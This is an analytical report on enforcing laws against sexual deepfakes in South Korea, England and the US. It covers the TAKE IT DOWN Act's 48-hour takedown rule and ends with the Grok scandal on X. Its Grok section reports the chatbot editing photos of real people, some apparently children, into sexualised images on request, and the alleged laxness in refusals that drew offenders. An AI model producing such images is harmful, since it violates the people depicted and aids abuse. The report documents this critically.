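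Beck, writing in July 2026, counted only three defendants in the Act's first 14 months. The government has also used the Act against websites, seizing two domains in June that had carried hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. States also bring their own prosecutions. Almost every state had some law on deepfakes before Congress acted, though Ohio had no law specifically about them.

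Beck thinks the Act works against the most prolific and persistent offenders but doubts it will do much about a single ex-boyfriend or classmate. The lawyer Matthew Faranda-Diedrich told Michigan Public that he has five or six deepfake cases open at any one time and that most involve offenders and victims aged 14 to 16. Federal prosecutors rarely charge anyone that young. South Korean police have pursued teenagers as well as adults, so the country is a much better example of what happens when a state tries to enforce such a law against ordinary users.

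### The Korean law of 2024

In August 2024, South Koreans learned of chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where members shared AI-made sexual images of people they knew, often classmates. The National Assembly amended the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes within weeks, and the changes took effect on 16 October.

Until then, making a sexual fake of someone was a crime only if the maker meant to distribute it. Suspects could say that the fakes were for their own use, and prosecutors had to prove otherwise. The amendment deleted the requirement of intent to distribute, so editing or synthesising a person's face, body or voice into sexual material against their will is now a crime in itself, and the maximum sentence rose from five years to seven. A new paragraph of the law punishes anyone who possesses, buys, stores or views such material with up to three years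 in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A late draft of that paragraph covered only people who acted "knowingly". Legislators removed the word because they feared that suspects would plead ignorance, although Korean criminal law requires intent in any case.

For fakes of adults, Korean law therefore restricts private conduct more than either English or US federal law. A Korean who uses an image model at home to make sexual fakes of a colleague, without showing them to anyone, breaks the law both by making the pictures and by keeping them, though the police may never find out.

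### Counting the Korean cases

Korean police run year-long campaigns against online sexual crime and publish the results each November. They count deepfakes in two ways, which makes the figures easy to misread. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) gives both counts for the campaign that ran from November 2024 to October 2025. Police recorded 1,553 "false video" offences, which fall under the sexual crimes Act that legislators amended in 2024, and 1,827 deepfake offences of all kinds. The larger figure also includes AI-made or AI-edited images of minors, which fall under a separate child-protection heading. The difference of 274 should be the cases involving minors. The Korea Herald says that police counted those cases in both categories, but the four categories of crime add up exactly to the campaign's total of 4,413, so double counting within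 that total is unlikely.

*아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) gives the totals for the 2026 campaign, which ran from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026. *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박* (성, 2026) gives the exact shares by age. The table also includes police figures for the calendar years 2023 and 2024.

| Period | Offences covered | Reported | Solved | Suspects | Teenagers |
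|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Deepfakes | 180 | about 48% | 120 | 76% |
| 2024 | Deepfakes | 1,202 | – | 682 | 80% |
| Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | Deepfakes, including those of minors | 1,827 | 1,462 (80%) | 1,438 | 61.8% |
| Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | False videos only | 1,553 | – | – | – |
| Nov 2025–Oct 2026 | False videos only | 1,168 | – | – | 59.5% |
| Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | All online sexual crime | 3,270 | 2,273 (69.5%) | 2,406 | – |
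| Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | All online sexual crime | 4,413 | 3,411 (77.3%) | 3,557 | 47.6% |
| Nov 2025–Oct 2026 | All online sexual crime | 4,411 | 3,267 (74.1%) | 3,430 | 44.6% |

"Solved" means that police have identified and caught a suspect, whether or not a court convicted anyone. The rows for 2024 and the 2025 campaign overlap by two months, so they can't be added together. The teenage share for the 2025 campaign is given as 47.6 per cent, but 1,761 teenage suspects out of 3,557 is 49.5 per cent, possibly because some suspects were counted more than once. That seems to have happened in the half-year results for 2026, reported in 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026), where the age groups add up to 1,541 although police caught 1,506 people.

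The police also recorded 1,176 deepfake offences from January to October 2026, down 26.6 per cent from 1,603 in the same months of 2025. The whole campaign, which began six weeks earlier, counted only 1,168 false videos, so the larger number almost certainly includes the cases involving minors. 이데일리's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) gives a much lower count of 565 deepfake crimes in 2024, up from 32 in 2020, presumably on a narrower basis. On any of these counts, the crime grew sharply up to 2024, and both police series fall in 2026.

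### Friends, undercover officers and foreign companies

Some cases start when a friend of the victim sees the images. *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (김 and 안, 2026) describes a woman who learned that someone had turned her social media photographs into pornography after a friend noticed them on Telegram. But a closed chat room may contain nobody who knows the victim, or nobody willing to tell her.

Korean police have therefore relied increasingly on officers who join such rooms under a false identity. The law has allowed this for crimes against minors since September 2021, and for crimes against adults since June 2025. In the 2026 campaign police ran 879 undercover operations, about 243 per cent more than the year before, and caught 877 people through them, a quarter of all the suspects in the campaign.

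Jung (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that one of these operations led to a traffic officer from a Seoul police station. Officers in Busan got a court's permission in December 2025 to enter a Telegram room, and one of them watched it for several months before identifying him. The search warrant mentioned three images, but investigators found about 5,600 illegal files, about 2,600 of them deepfakes. They say he used AI apps to make more than 400 fakes of people he knew, starting in March 2022, and shared dozens of deepfakes through Telegram.

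Police allege that he began sharing pictures in August 2025, more than three years after he started making them. The sharing exposed him, and the older files came to light only because he still had them. His case also gives little reason to think the law deters people, since he presumably knew it better than most and police had investigated him for a similar offence before he joined the force. That investigation ended in a suspended indictment, which in Korea means that the prosecutor accepts there is a case but decides not to take it to court.

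Catching a seller can expose far more people than placing an undercover officer in a single room. From 2023 to February 2026, a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would make sexual deepfakes of his customers' acquaintances. Customers sent him photographs and bought the results. Police caught him and 112 of the buyers, all of them men. Each buyer had to tell the seller what he wanted and whom it should show, which presumably left a record. A customer who could run an open-weight image model would not have needed the seller, and police would have had no record to follow.

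Identifying an anonymous account often depends on companies abroad. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) cites police data from an Amnesty International forum showing that South Korean police had sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58 per cent. A response may not contain a name, so the identification rate is probably lower. South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police obtain electronic evidence across borders, although the Council of Europe invited it to do so in 2023. A police official at the forum urged the government to join.

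For years Telegram was the hardest platform to investigate because it gave the Korean police almost nothing. In September 2024, after French police had arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, and Korean police had opened an inquiry into the company, Telegram apologised to the Korean media regulator and removed a batch of videos. It also announced that it would hand over the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules if the authorities made a valid legal request. In January 2025 Seoul police arrested the head of a blackmail ring with 234 victims, and said it was the first Korean investigation for which Telegram had supplied data. People who shared deepfakes on Telegram now had a real chance of being identified, and this change required no new law. However, Telegram could reverse its policy, and users could move to another app.

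### England and Wales

Police in England and Wales have brought few charges under comparable offences. In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to disclose private sexual photographs or films, but prosecutors had to prove an intent to cause distress, and the offence did not cover pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. New offences under the Online Safety Act 2023 removed both limits on 31 January 2024. Sharing a real or fake intimate image without consent is now enough for a conviction. If the sharer meant to cause distress or wanted sexual gratification, the maximum sentence is two years.

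In 2019 the BBC obtained figures on the older offence from 19 police forces. Investigations had risen from 852 in 2015–16 to 1,853 in 2018–19, while charges had fallen from 207 to 158, or from about one for every four investigations to one for every twelve. More than a third of victims decided not to go on with the case. The domestic abuse charity Refuge later asked forces for their records from January 2019 to July 2022. The forces that answered had recorded 13,860 intimate-image offences, of which about 4 per cent had led to a charge and fewer still can have led to a conviction.

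These figures mostly concern real photographs, often shared by former partners. The 2024 offence covers both real and fake images, so its charging data will not show how many cases involved AI. The new offence may work better than the old one because victims now have a right to anonymity and prosecutors no longer need to prove motive. However, only magistrates can try the basic offence, so the prosecution normally has to start a case within six months, and a woman may discover a picture long after someone shared it. The government promised in 2025 to extend the limit.

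The English 4 per cent and the Korean 80 per cent are not directly comparable, because the English figure counts charges and the Korean one counts cases where police have caught a suspect. Some Korean suspects are under 14, the age of criminal responsibility, and prosecutors will have dropped other cases, as they did with the traffic officer the first time. Still, the gap is too wide for definitions to explain all of it. If police in both countries learned of half the fakes that people share, an English sharer would have a 2 per cent chance of being charged (0.5 × 0.04), and a Korean sharer would have a 40 per cent chance of being caught (0.5 × 0.80). If Nagin is right that the certainty of being caught is what deters people, Korean sharers have much more reason to stop.

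### More deterrence, more offending or more reporting

Korean police caught 47.8 per cent more suspects in the 2025 campaign than in the year before. A rise like that could come from more crime, more complaints, better detective work or a wider law. Simple arithmetic settles part of the question, because:

suspects = recorded offences × share solved × suspects per solved case

The number of suspects grew by a factor of 1.478 between the two years. This is the product of the changes in recorded offences (1.350), the share of offences solved (1.112) and suspects per solved case (0.985). Police solved a larger share of cases, but roughly three-quarters of the increase in suspects came from the rise in recorded offences.

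Recorded offences depend on how many people offend, how many offences police hear about, and what the law counts as an offence. All three probably changed at about the same time. AI tools became easier to use, the Telegram scandal gave victims and schools a reason to look for fakes and report them, and two weeks before the campaign began, the amended Act made it a crime to make fakes for oneself, keep them or view them. According to The Korea Herald, officials attributed the rise partly to the technology and partly to the wider law. The police totals don't show how much each cause contributed, so the record number of arrests in 2025 is weak evidence for any of them.

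The fall in 2026 is more informative, because the law on making and keeping fakes was the same in both years. Police also ran more than three times as many undercover operations, which should have raised the number of recorded offences, yet false video offences fell from 1,553 to 1,168. The 2026 campaign was 16 days shorter, but the daily rate still fell by about 21 per cent. Online sexual crime as a whole stayed level, so the fall was specific to deepfakes. Police attribute it to heavier penalties and the government-wide response. If they are right that enforcement worked, the chance of getting caught probably did more than the penalties. Only 148 of the 3,430 suspects went into custody, and most deepfake suspects are teenagers, whom the juvenile system usually treats more leniently.

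By contrast, the media regulator's figures rose in 2026. The Korea Communications Standards Commission, which decides whether to have online content removed or blocked, received 17,378 deepfake sex videos between January and August, according to The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026). It received 1,913 in 2021, 7,187 in 2023, 23,109 in 2024 and 15,808 in 2025. The article calls the videos pending, but its figures count videos received in each period, not the backlog. At the same pace, the total for 2026 would be about 26,000, the highest yet.

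Recorded offences can fall while the number of videos rises, because one offender may make hundreds of fakes and copies of an old one can reappear for years. An official of the commission told the Amnesty forum that overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests. When a site does not comply, the commission asks Korean internet providers to block access, but the original stays online for others to copy. Offenders may also have left the chat rooms that police infiltrate for places and tools that police see less of. In that case recorded offences would fall while the number of victims stayed the same. Complaints may also have fallen because the scandal of 2024 is no longer in the news.

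Another possible explanation is that the arrests taught teenagers the law. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said at the forum that many young suspects had treated the fakes as entertainment among friends and did not realise they were committing a serious crime. Suspects have an obvious reason to claim this, and in the Dutch study of tenants and farmers, knowledge of the rules did not explain who obeyed them. But if many teenagers really did not know, thousands of well-publicised arrests would have taught them the rule as well as frightened them. Teenagers' share of deepfake suspects has dropped from 80 per cent in 2024 to just under 60, which fits this explanation but would also fit police turning their attention to adult sellers and site operators.

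An anonymous annual survey of Korean pupils could show whether the law had reduced both the making and the sharing of sexual deepfakes or only the sharing, which police statistics can't do. It would ask them whether they had made a sexual fake of someone and, separately, whether they had shared one. The Dutch study's randomised-response method would work in Korean schools.

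## The 48-hour takedown rule

Arresting the man who posted a sexual fake does not remove it from the internet. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) call swift removal the most urgent priority of people whose intimate images have been shared, and police seldom act swiftly. The second half of the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) therefore requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. The requirement took effect on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer-protection agency, enforces it.

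### Which services have to comply

The rule applies to any website, app or online service that is open to the public and is mainly a forum for what its users post. It also applies to any service that publishes or hosts non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as a regular part of its business. Small firms are not exempt, and Congress extended the FTC's usual powers so that the rule covers non-profits too.

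| Service | Under the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Social network, image host, gaming platform | Yes | Mainly a forum for users' content |
| Messaging app | Yes | Messages count as users' content |
| Email, broadband provider | No | Congress excluded both by name |
| Site whose operators choose the content | Usually not | Congress excluded these sites, with an exception |
| The same, if it regularly publishes NCII | Yes | The exception |
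| Nudification tool | Unclear | Depends on whether it makes NCII "available" |
| Someone's own laptop | No | Not a service to the public |

The FTC's guidance for businesses lists messaging services alongside social media. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act has no exception for end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the recipients can read a message. It is less certain that the Act covers a picture sent to one person, because victims can request the removal of images "published on" the platform, and the Act does not define publishing. A fake posted in a chat room with hundreds of members surely qualifies. The pictures Strahler sent to his victims' mothers may not, and even if the platform had removed them, the mothers would still have had copies on their phones.

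The rule covers some sites whose operators choose the content themselves, though Harlan and colleagues report an objection from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the US helpline for victims of NCII, that it misses such sites. A site that posts only stolen nudes has to comply even if its owner picks every picture, because publishing them is its regular business. A gossip site that runs such a picture once probably does not have to.

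### What a request contains

A request must be in writing and contain (1) the person's signature, physical or electronic; (2) enough information for the platform to find the image; (3) a short statement that she believes in good faith that someone published it without her consent, with any facts that help the platform judge this; and (4) a way to contact her. Someone she authorises can send it for her, and she does not need an account on the platform.

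She does not have to name the person who posted the image or show that he meant harm. She may not have to show that a fake is convincing either, though this is untested. The criminal offence covers only fakes that could pass for real, but the removal duty, read literally, covers any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person, including crude fakes.

The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. Within the same 48 hours, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", so the victim does not have to report each one. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes the meaning of "reasonable efforts" as unclear.

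The clock starts with the request, not with the post, and people see most images soon after they go up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, write that online content peaks within 30 hours. Suppose that the rate of new views halves every h hours, that the victim finds the image after d hours, and that the platform removes it r hours after that. The share of views that removal prevents is:

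Share prevented = 2^(−(d + r)/h)

If h and d are both 24 hours, which are invented values, a platform that takes the full 48 hours prevents 2^(−3), or 12.5 per cent, of the views. One that acts within an hour prevents about 49 per cent. The delay before the victim finds the image matters just as much as the platform's delay, and no duty on platforms shortens it.

The Act treats a platform that fails to reasonably comply as breaking an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, which carries civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If the FTC counted each ignored request as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them would risk about $53 million. The Act leaves enforcement of this part to the FTC and gives victims no right to sue the platform under it.

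### Why the image's origin does not matter

When the FTC (2026) announced the start of enforcement, it described the rule as covering images "real or fake". The procedure also doesn't depend on which tool made a fake. Meta can delete a nude fake from Instagram whether it was made on a laptop or through a website.

The rule avoids the hardest steps in the enforcement chain. The victim or a friend finds the image, a signed statement takes the place of proof in court, and nobody has to trace the picture to a person. The authorities enforce the rule against a company, often a large one with offices in the United States.

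### How platforms recognise copies

A platform that wants to remove copies needs to recognise them without having staff look at every upload. The usual method is hash matching. A hash is a short string of bits that software calculates from an image, much too short to contain the picture itself, and platforms use it as a fingerprint. They have long checked uploads in this way against databases of known child abuse images. StopNCII, a free service that the Revenge Porn Helpline runs, uses the method for adults. The FTC recommends it to victims, and it works like this:

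1. The victim opens a case on the StopNCII website and selects the image on her phone or computer.
2. Software calculates the fingerprint on her device. The image never leaves it.
3. StopNCII sends the fingerprint to the platforms that take part.
4. When someone uploads a picture to one of those platforms, its software calculates the new picture's fingerprint and compares the two.
5. If they are close enough, the platform blocks the upload.

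The fingerprints of two copies only need to be close because these fingerprints record the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so saving the file again at lower quality changes only a few bits. Suppose a platform uses 256-bit fingerprints and treats two pictures as copies if 31 or fewer bits differ. Two unrelated pictures will differ in about 128 bits, with a standard deviation of 8 if the bits behave like coin tosses. An accidental match would be about twelve standard deviations below the average, so false matches should be very rare.

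For the same reason, the method misses new variants. A man with a model on his laptop can run the same prompt again from different random noise and, in seconds, get another picture of the same woman in a different pose. The matching software treats this as an unrelated picture. Li and colleagues add that people can get an existing picture past the filters by editing it. The legal duty is similarly limited to identical copies. The victim therefore has to find the variant and send another request, which takes her much longer than it took him to make the picture.

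Fakes also weaken the main advantage of StopNCII, which is that a victim can register an image before anyone posts it. A woman who sent a boyfriend a nude photograph may still have the file and can register it on the day they split up, but she can't register a fake she has never seen. The service becomes useful once she has a copy of the posted fake, because people who repost a picture mostly just copy it.

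The Act doesn't require platforms to hash removed images or share the hashes, but the FTC's guidance encourages hashing to stop the images from reappearing. It also suggests sharing the hashes with StopNCII or, for images of minors, with Take It Down, a service that has the same name as the Act but is run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

### An audit of X before the Act

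Before the Act, Li and colleagues tested how X, formerly Twitter, treated two kinds of removal request. They generated 50 realistic nude pictures of people who do not exist, posted them on X and reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported 25 through X's own channel for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 as copyright infringements under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. They then tracked the posts for 21 days.

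| | Nudity reports | Copyright notices |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 0 | 25, all within 25 hours |
| Posting accounts | 5 | 5 |
| Accounts suspended | 0 | 5, temporarily |

The sample is small, but chance doesn't explain the gap well. If X's true removal rate for images in nudity reports were 11 per cent, the probability that it would remove none of 25 would be 0.89^25, or about 5 per cent. That calculation assumes 25 independent decisions, which is doubtful because the images were on only five accounts. The team also kept the posts' audience small to protect users, so X's staff may have treated these reports as less urgent than one about an image that was spreading.

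In Hindi (2026), *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, lead author Li Qiwei concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. That is a strong argument for a legal duty to remove the images, because most victims could not use copyright notices instead. Copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so a victim may hold the copyright in a selfie but not in a picture her partner took. For a deepfake, she would hold at most the copyright in the photograph the maker started from. A copyright notice must also include her full name and address.

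Nobody seems to have repeated the audit since the 48-hour rule took effect. Harlan and colleagues examined the reporting forms of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search, but did not test whether the companies removed anything. Most of the services left a reported image visible while staff decided, and some reports hid it only from the person who complained. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) describes similar problems, based on accounts from 13 survivors who found reporting systems hostile, opaque and ineffective. The Act does not require platforms to publish figures on requests or removals, so outsiders can't tell how often they meet the deadline.

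### Enforcement since May 2026

A week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to remind 15 large companies of it, including Meta, X, TikTok, Discord and Snapchat. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or has no way to submit one. Complainants give the locations of up to five images per report, according to the FTC, and describe what happened when they asked for their removal. The FTC cannot delete the images itself.

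On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, which alter a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear nude. The FTC said the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. According to the template it published (FTC, 2026), the letters were not formal findings of a violation, and the companies had 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply.

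These were unusual first targets for a takedown rule. A nudification tool typically delivers its picture to one customer, and the woman in the photograph doesn't know there is anything to remove. Harlan and colleagues also think the Act leaves unclear what duties apply to companies that build such tools but do not host users' content. The FTC may have sent the letters mainly because federal law does not forbid making a nude fake of an adult, and the platform rule gave the agency some basis for contacting the companies.

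By early December the FTC had apparently brought no lawsuit and reached no settlement under the rule, and it had not published a count of complaints. In September it published advice for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). In October the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics, a firm that sold help to people blackmailed over sexual images, and a court temporarily halted its business. That case is about whether the firm misled its customers, not about a failure to remove images.

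Six months is a short time for a federal agency to investigate a company and sue it. Some platforms will have complied without a lawsuit to avoid the penalty. But no platform has yet paid one, and research on deterrence suggests that the prospect of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty, which is $53,088.

### False requests and wrongful removal

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative wants these images removed, but it warns that the Act is open to abuse because it has no safeguards against false complaints. Anyone can sign a form claiming to be the person in a picture. A former partner could use it against an adult performer's lawful work, for example, and a reviewer cannot tell from the picture alone whether she consented to its publication. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 20 other organisations have also criticised the drafting, according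 to All About Cookies' *Take It Down Act Goes Into Full Effect May 19*.

The platform's incentives favour removal. The Act protects it from claims over material it removes in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, while keeping an unlawful one risks a penalty. If a reviewer thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that a request is genuine, and that the FTC would penalise one wrongful refusal in 100, the expected cost of refusing is 0.1 × 0.01 × $53,088, or about $53. A single post is likely to earn the platform far less than that, so it is cheaper to delete the post without looking closely.

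The copyright half of the X audit suggests that platforms do behave like this. X removed all 25 pictures reported in notices from people who did not exist. The pictures were also AI-generated, and US law gives little or no copyright protection to images generated from a prompt. The researchers were not testing false notices, so this is only indirect evidence, but it comes from the same result that shows legal pressure working. In Hindi's article, Li similarly warns that a law requiring fast removals risks collateral damage.

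Defenders of the rule can answer that a platform has to act only on a valid request, and that the protection for mistakes covers only removals where unlawful publication is apparent from the facts. They can also argue that a mistaken removal does less harm than a sexual fake, because someone can usually repost a lawful picture but nobody can make strangers forget the fake. I find this convincing for ordinary users, but much less so for a performer whose income depends on her account.

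Copyright law has two safeguards that Congress left out of the 48-hour rule. People who knowingly send false notices can be liable for damages, and users whose material is removed can send a counter-notice. The platform must then normally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Congress could add liability for false notices without slowing removals. Adding counter-notices would be a mistake, because someone who posted a fake could get it restored by sending one, and the victim would have to go to court to keep it offline.

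### Encrypted services

An encrypted messaging company cannot see the pictures its users send, so it cannot compare them with a fingerprint on its servers. To look for copies, it would have to weaken the encryption or check pictures on users' devices. Critics fear that companies will do one of these to be safe, which would affect every user of the service.

The Act gives encrypted messaging companies a reasonable defence. It requires only "reasonable efforts" to remove "known" copies, and a company can hardly know of a copy it cannot see. If a member of a group chat reports a picture, the company may be able to act against the account or the group without reading anyone else's messages. But the FTC's guidance lists messaging among the services the rule covers and does not explain what an encrypted service has to do, so a cautious company might prefer not to test this defence in court.

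### What removal leaves untouched

A takedown request can't remove a picture that nobody has posted, and a successful request removes only the platform's copies. The maker still has the original on his computer, along with the model and any add-on file trained on the victim's face, and he can post the picture elsewhere the same day. In Hindi's article, Li describes survivors searching for their own images, documenting and reporting them, checking afterwards, and starting again when the images reappear on another site.

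The rule doesn't identify the maker either. It doesn't require platforms to pass the uploader's details to the police or close the account. A quick removal could even hinder a prosecution if the platform kept no copy. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a number, partly so that the victim, the company and the police know they are discussing the same image.

Some hosts ignore takedown requests, as Korean officials have found with overseas sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the sharing of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan and two large forums they did not name. They examined what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes, a leading site for such material, closed a week later. MrDeepfakes had announced that a "critical service provider"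 had permanently withdrawn its service.

To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a method called synthetic control. They found the mix of other pornographic subforums whose activity had best tracked the deepfake sections before the two events, and used it to predict the weeks that followed:

Predicted posts in week t = w₁ × X₁(t) + w₂ × X₂(t) + …

Each X is the number of posts in one of the other subforums, and each w is that subforum's weight. The estimated effect is the gap between the real number and the prediction. If the Act had deterred people, the real numbers should have fallen below the prediction. On all three sites they stayed level with the prediction or rose above it, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that any site was taking deepfakes down.

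The comparison can't separate the effect of the Act from that of the closure, which probably sent some users to these forums. It also can't rule out that better generators were increasing deepfakes faster than other pornography, and on one forum the increase began before either event. The data end in September 2025, almost eight months before the 48-hour duty took effect, so they could capture only the effect of advance notice of the duty, not of the duty itself. Still, one of the sites apparently ignores both copyright notices and requests under the Act. The FTC could fine its operators if it can identify them and they have assets within its reach.

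## Hosted image tools: Grok and the bans on nudification

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse to make a sexual fake, while a platform can delete one only after someone has made it. Elon Musk's company xAI mostly did not refuse such requests in the last days of 2025, when its chatbot Grok edited photographs of real people into sexualised pictures for anyone who asked on X, the social network Musk also controls.

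### Grok on X

A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, tell Grok to put her in a bikini or something worse, and get the result as a public post. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes pictures users made of children undressed, in sexual poses and sometimes physically harmed. According to Techdirt, a blog on technology and law, Musk joined the trend by having Grok put his own head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". After the press reported that children were among the targets, he said that people who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences".

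The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the total were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Each sampled picture stands for 230, so the 23,000 rests on only about 100 pictures, and chance alone could move it by a fifth either way. The group's definition of a sexualised picture includes swimwear, and a court would not treat every such picture as abuse material, so Vergnolle goes too far in treating the 23,000 as a minimum number of CSAM images. The New York Times counted only sexualised pictures of women, over nine days, and arrived at 1.8 million.

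Three million pictures in 11 days is about 190 a minute. No police force could investigate more than a small fraction of them, but xAI could stop them by changing its own software. Outsiders could count the pictures only because Grok posted them in public. Only xAI knows how many pictures people make in its separate Grok app, and nobody knows how many people make on their own computers.

The changes came within about two weeks. On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On 15 January Ofcom (2026), Britain's online-safety regulator, noted X's statement that it now had measures to stop the account from making intimate images of people. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised pictures on request, even when the user said that the person had not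 consented.

xAI had been free to do all this before the scandal. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when an outside estimate put its monthly users at more than 80 million. Kraakman's conditions for a useful gatekeeper fit the case quite well. On its own service xAI could prevent the misconduct at a reasonable cost, but it had too little reason of its own to do so until regulators and the press took an interest.

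### Reports, bans and a lawsuit against a user

A host can also close a user's account and report the user to the authorities. In a July 2026 court filing quoted by Techdirt, xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, since the start of the year, and that these led to at least 244 arrests.

That is one arrest for about every 300 reports. The ratio probably understates what the reports achieve, because arrests take months, several reports can concern one person, and many users live outside the United States. But xAI wrote the passage to show a court its diligence, and the figures don't distinguish pictures that Grok made from abuse images that people uploaded. Still, xAI can suspend accounts and report users, which a developer can't do when its model runs on other people's laptops.

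A host's records help the police only if the host hands them over. One of the victims now suing xAI is a girl from Wyoming whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images of her from a photograph taken when she was 11. According to her lawsuit, xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February but attached only the original, innocent photograph, and it did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address that would have identified the stepfather. If that is right, xAI detected the offence but then delayed attribution, the next step in the enforcement chain.

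The suit also alleges that the stepfather chose Grok because it refused fewer requests than other AI models. A strict company can therefore drive such users to a laxer one, so refusals protect victims only if most hosts refuse.

In the July filing, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, whom police had already arrested. It accuses him of using Grok to make sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM. xAI's terms of service require users to cover its losses, so it wants Harwood to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost it. Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be responsible for what users do, but he could not recall a platform suing a user in this way. He objects that xAI had allowed Grok to work the way Harwood used it. He also worries that the same argument would let xAI sue over any breach of its terms, criminal or not.

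Harwood is unlikely to have the money to cover several victims' claims, so the suit will probably matter more as a warning to other users. The suit also depends on xAI hosting the tool, since the company could sue him only because he had an account and had accepted its terms.

### What the regulators did

| Authority | Opened | Law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 | Open, no provisional finding |
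| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | 3 February | Data protection law | No outcome announced, as far as is known |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act | Open, undecided |
| California attorney general | 14 January | State law on intimate images and consumer protection | No outcome announced, as far as is known |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. It sent X legally binding demands for information and, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, planned to test Grok on X in February and March using accounts and devices its own researchers controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It dropped the part about children's access to pornography, without making a finding, after X fixed a fault in its age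 checks. If Ofcom decides that X probably broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, a court can order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

The Online Safety Act mostly regulates services on which users come across each other's content. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal pictures that people make in the standalone Grok app. A chatbot falls outside the Act if users interact only with it, it does not search the web, and it cannot produce pornography. If it can produce pornography, its operator has to check users' ages, but the duty to prevent illegal content covers a generated picture only when users can share it with each other or find it through a search.

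The Act therefore treats a picture that a man makes in the Grok app and keeps to himself much like one he makes on his laptop, although xAI may have the Grok picture on its servers. Hosted tools are easier to police than local ones only where a law places a duty on the host, and British law had not placed one on xAI for this part of Grok. Data protection law may fill some of the gap, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever the company processes it. The Information Commissioner's Office is examining how xAI developed and runs Grok, including whether it had safeguards against harmful edits.

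The criminal law also had a gap, because the English offence of creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent came into force only on 6 February 2026, after most of the pictures on X had appeared. Sharing such an image was already a crime, but Grok's account posted the pictures, so a prosecutor would have had to argue that the user who typed the request had shared the result.

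The EU case depends on the risk reports required by the Digital Services Act. Very large platforms must identify and reduce the risks their services create, and report on this every year. X has published three reports, and Vergnolle found that none mentions Grok. One describes the spread of CSAM on X as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and she wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave out an integrated service.

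California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. He does not appear to have announced a result.

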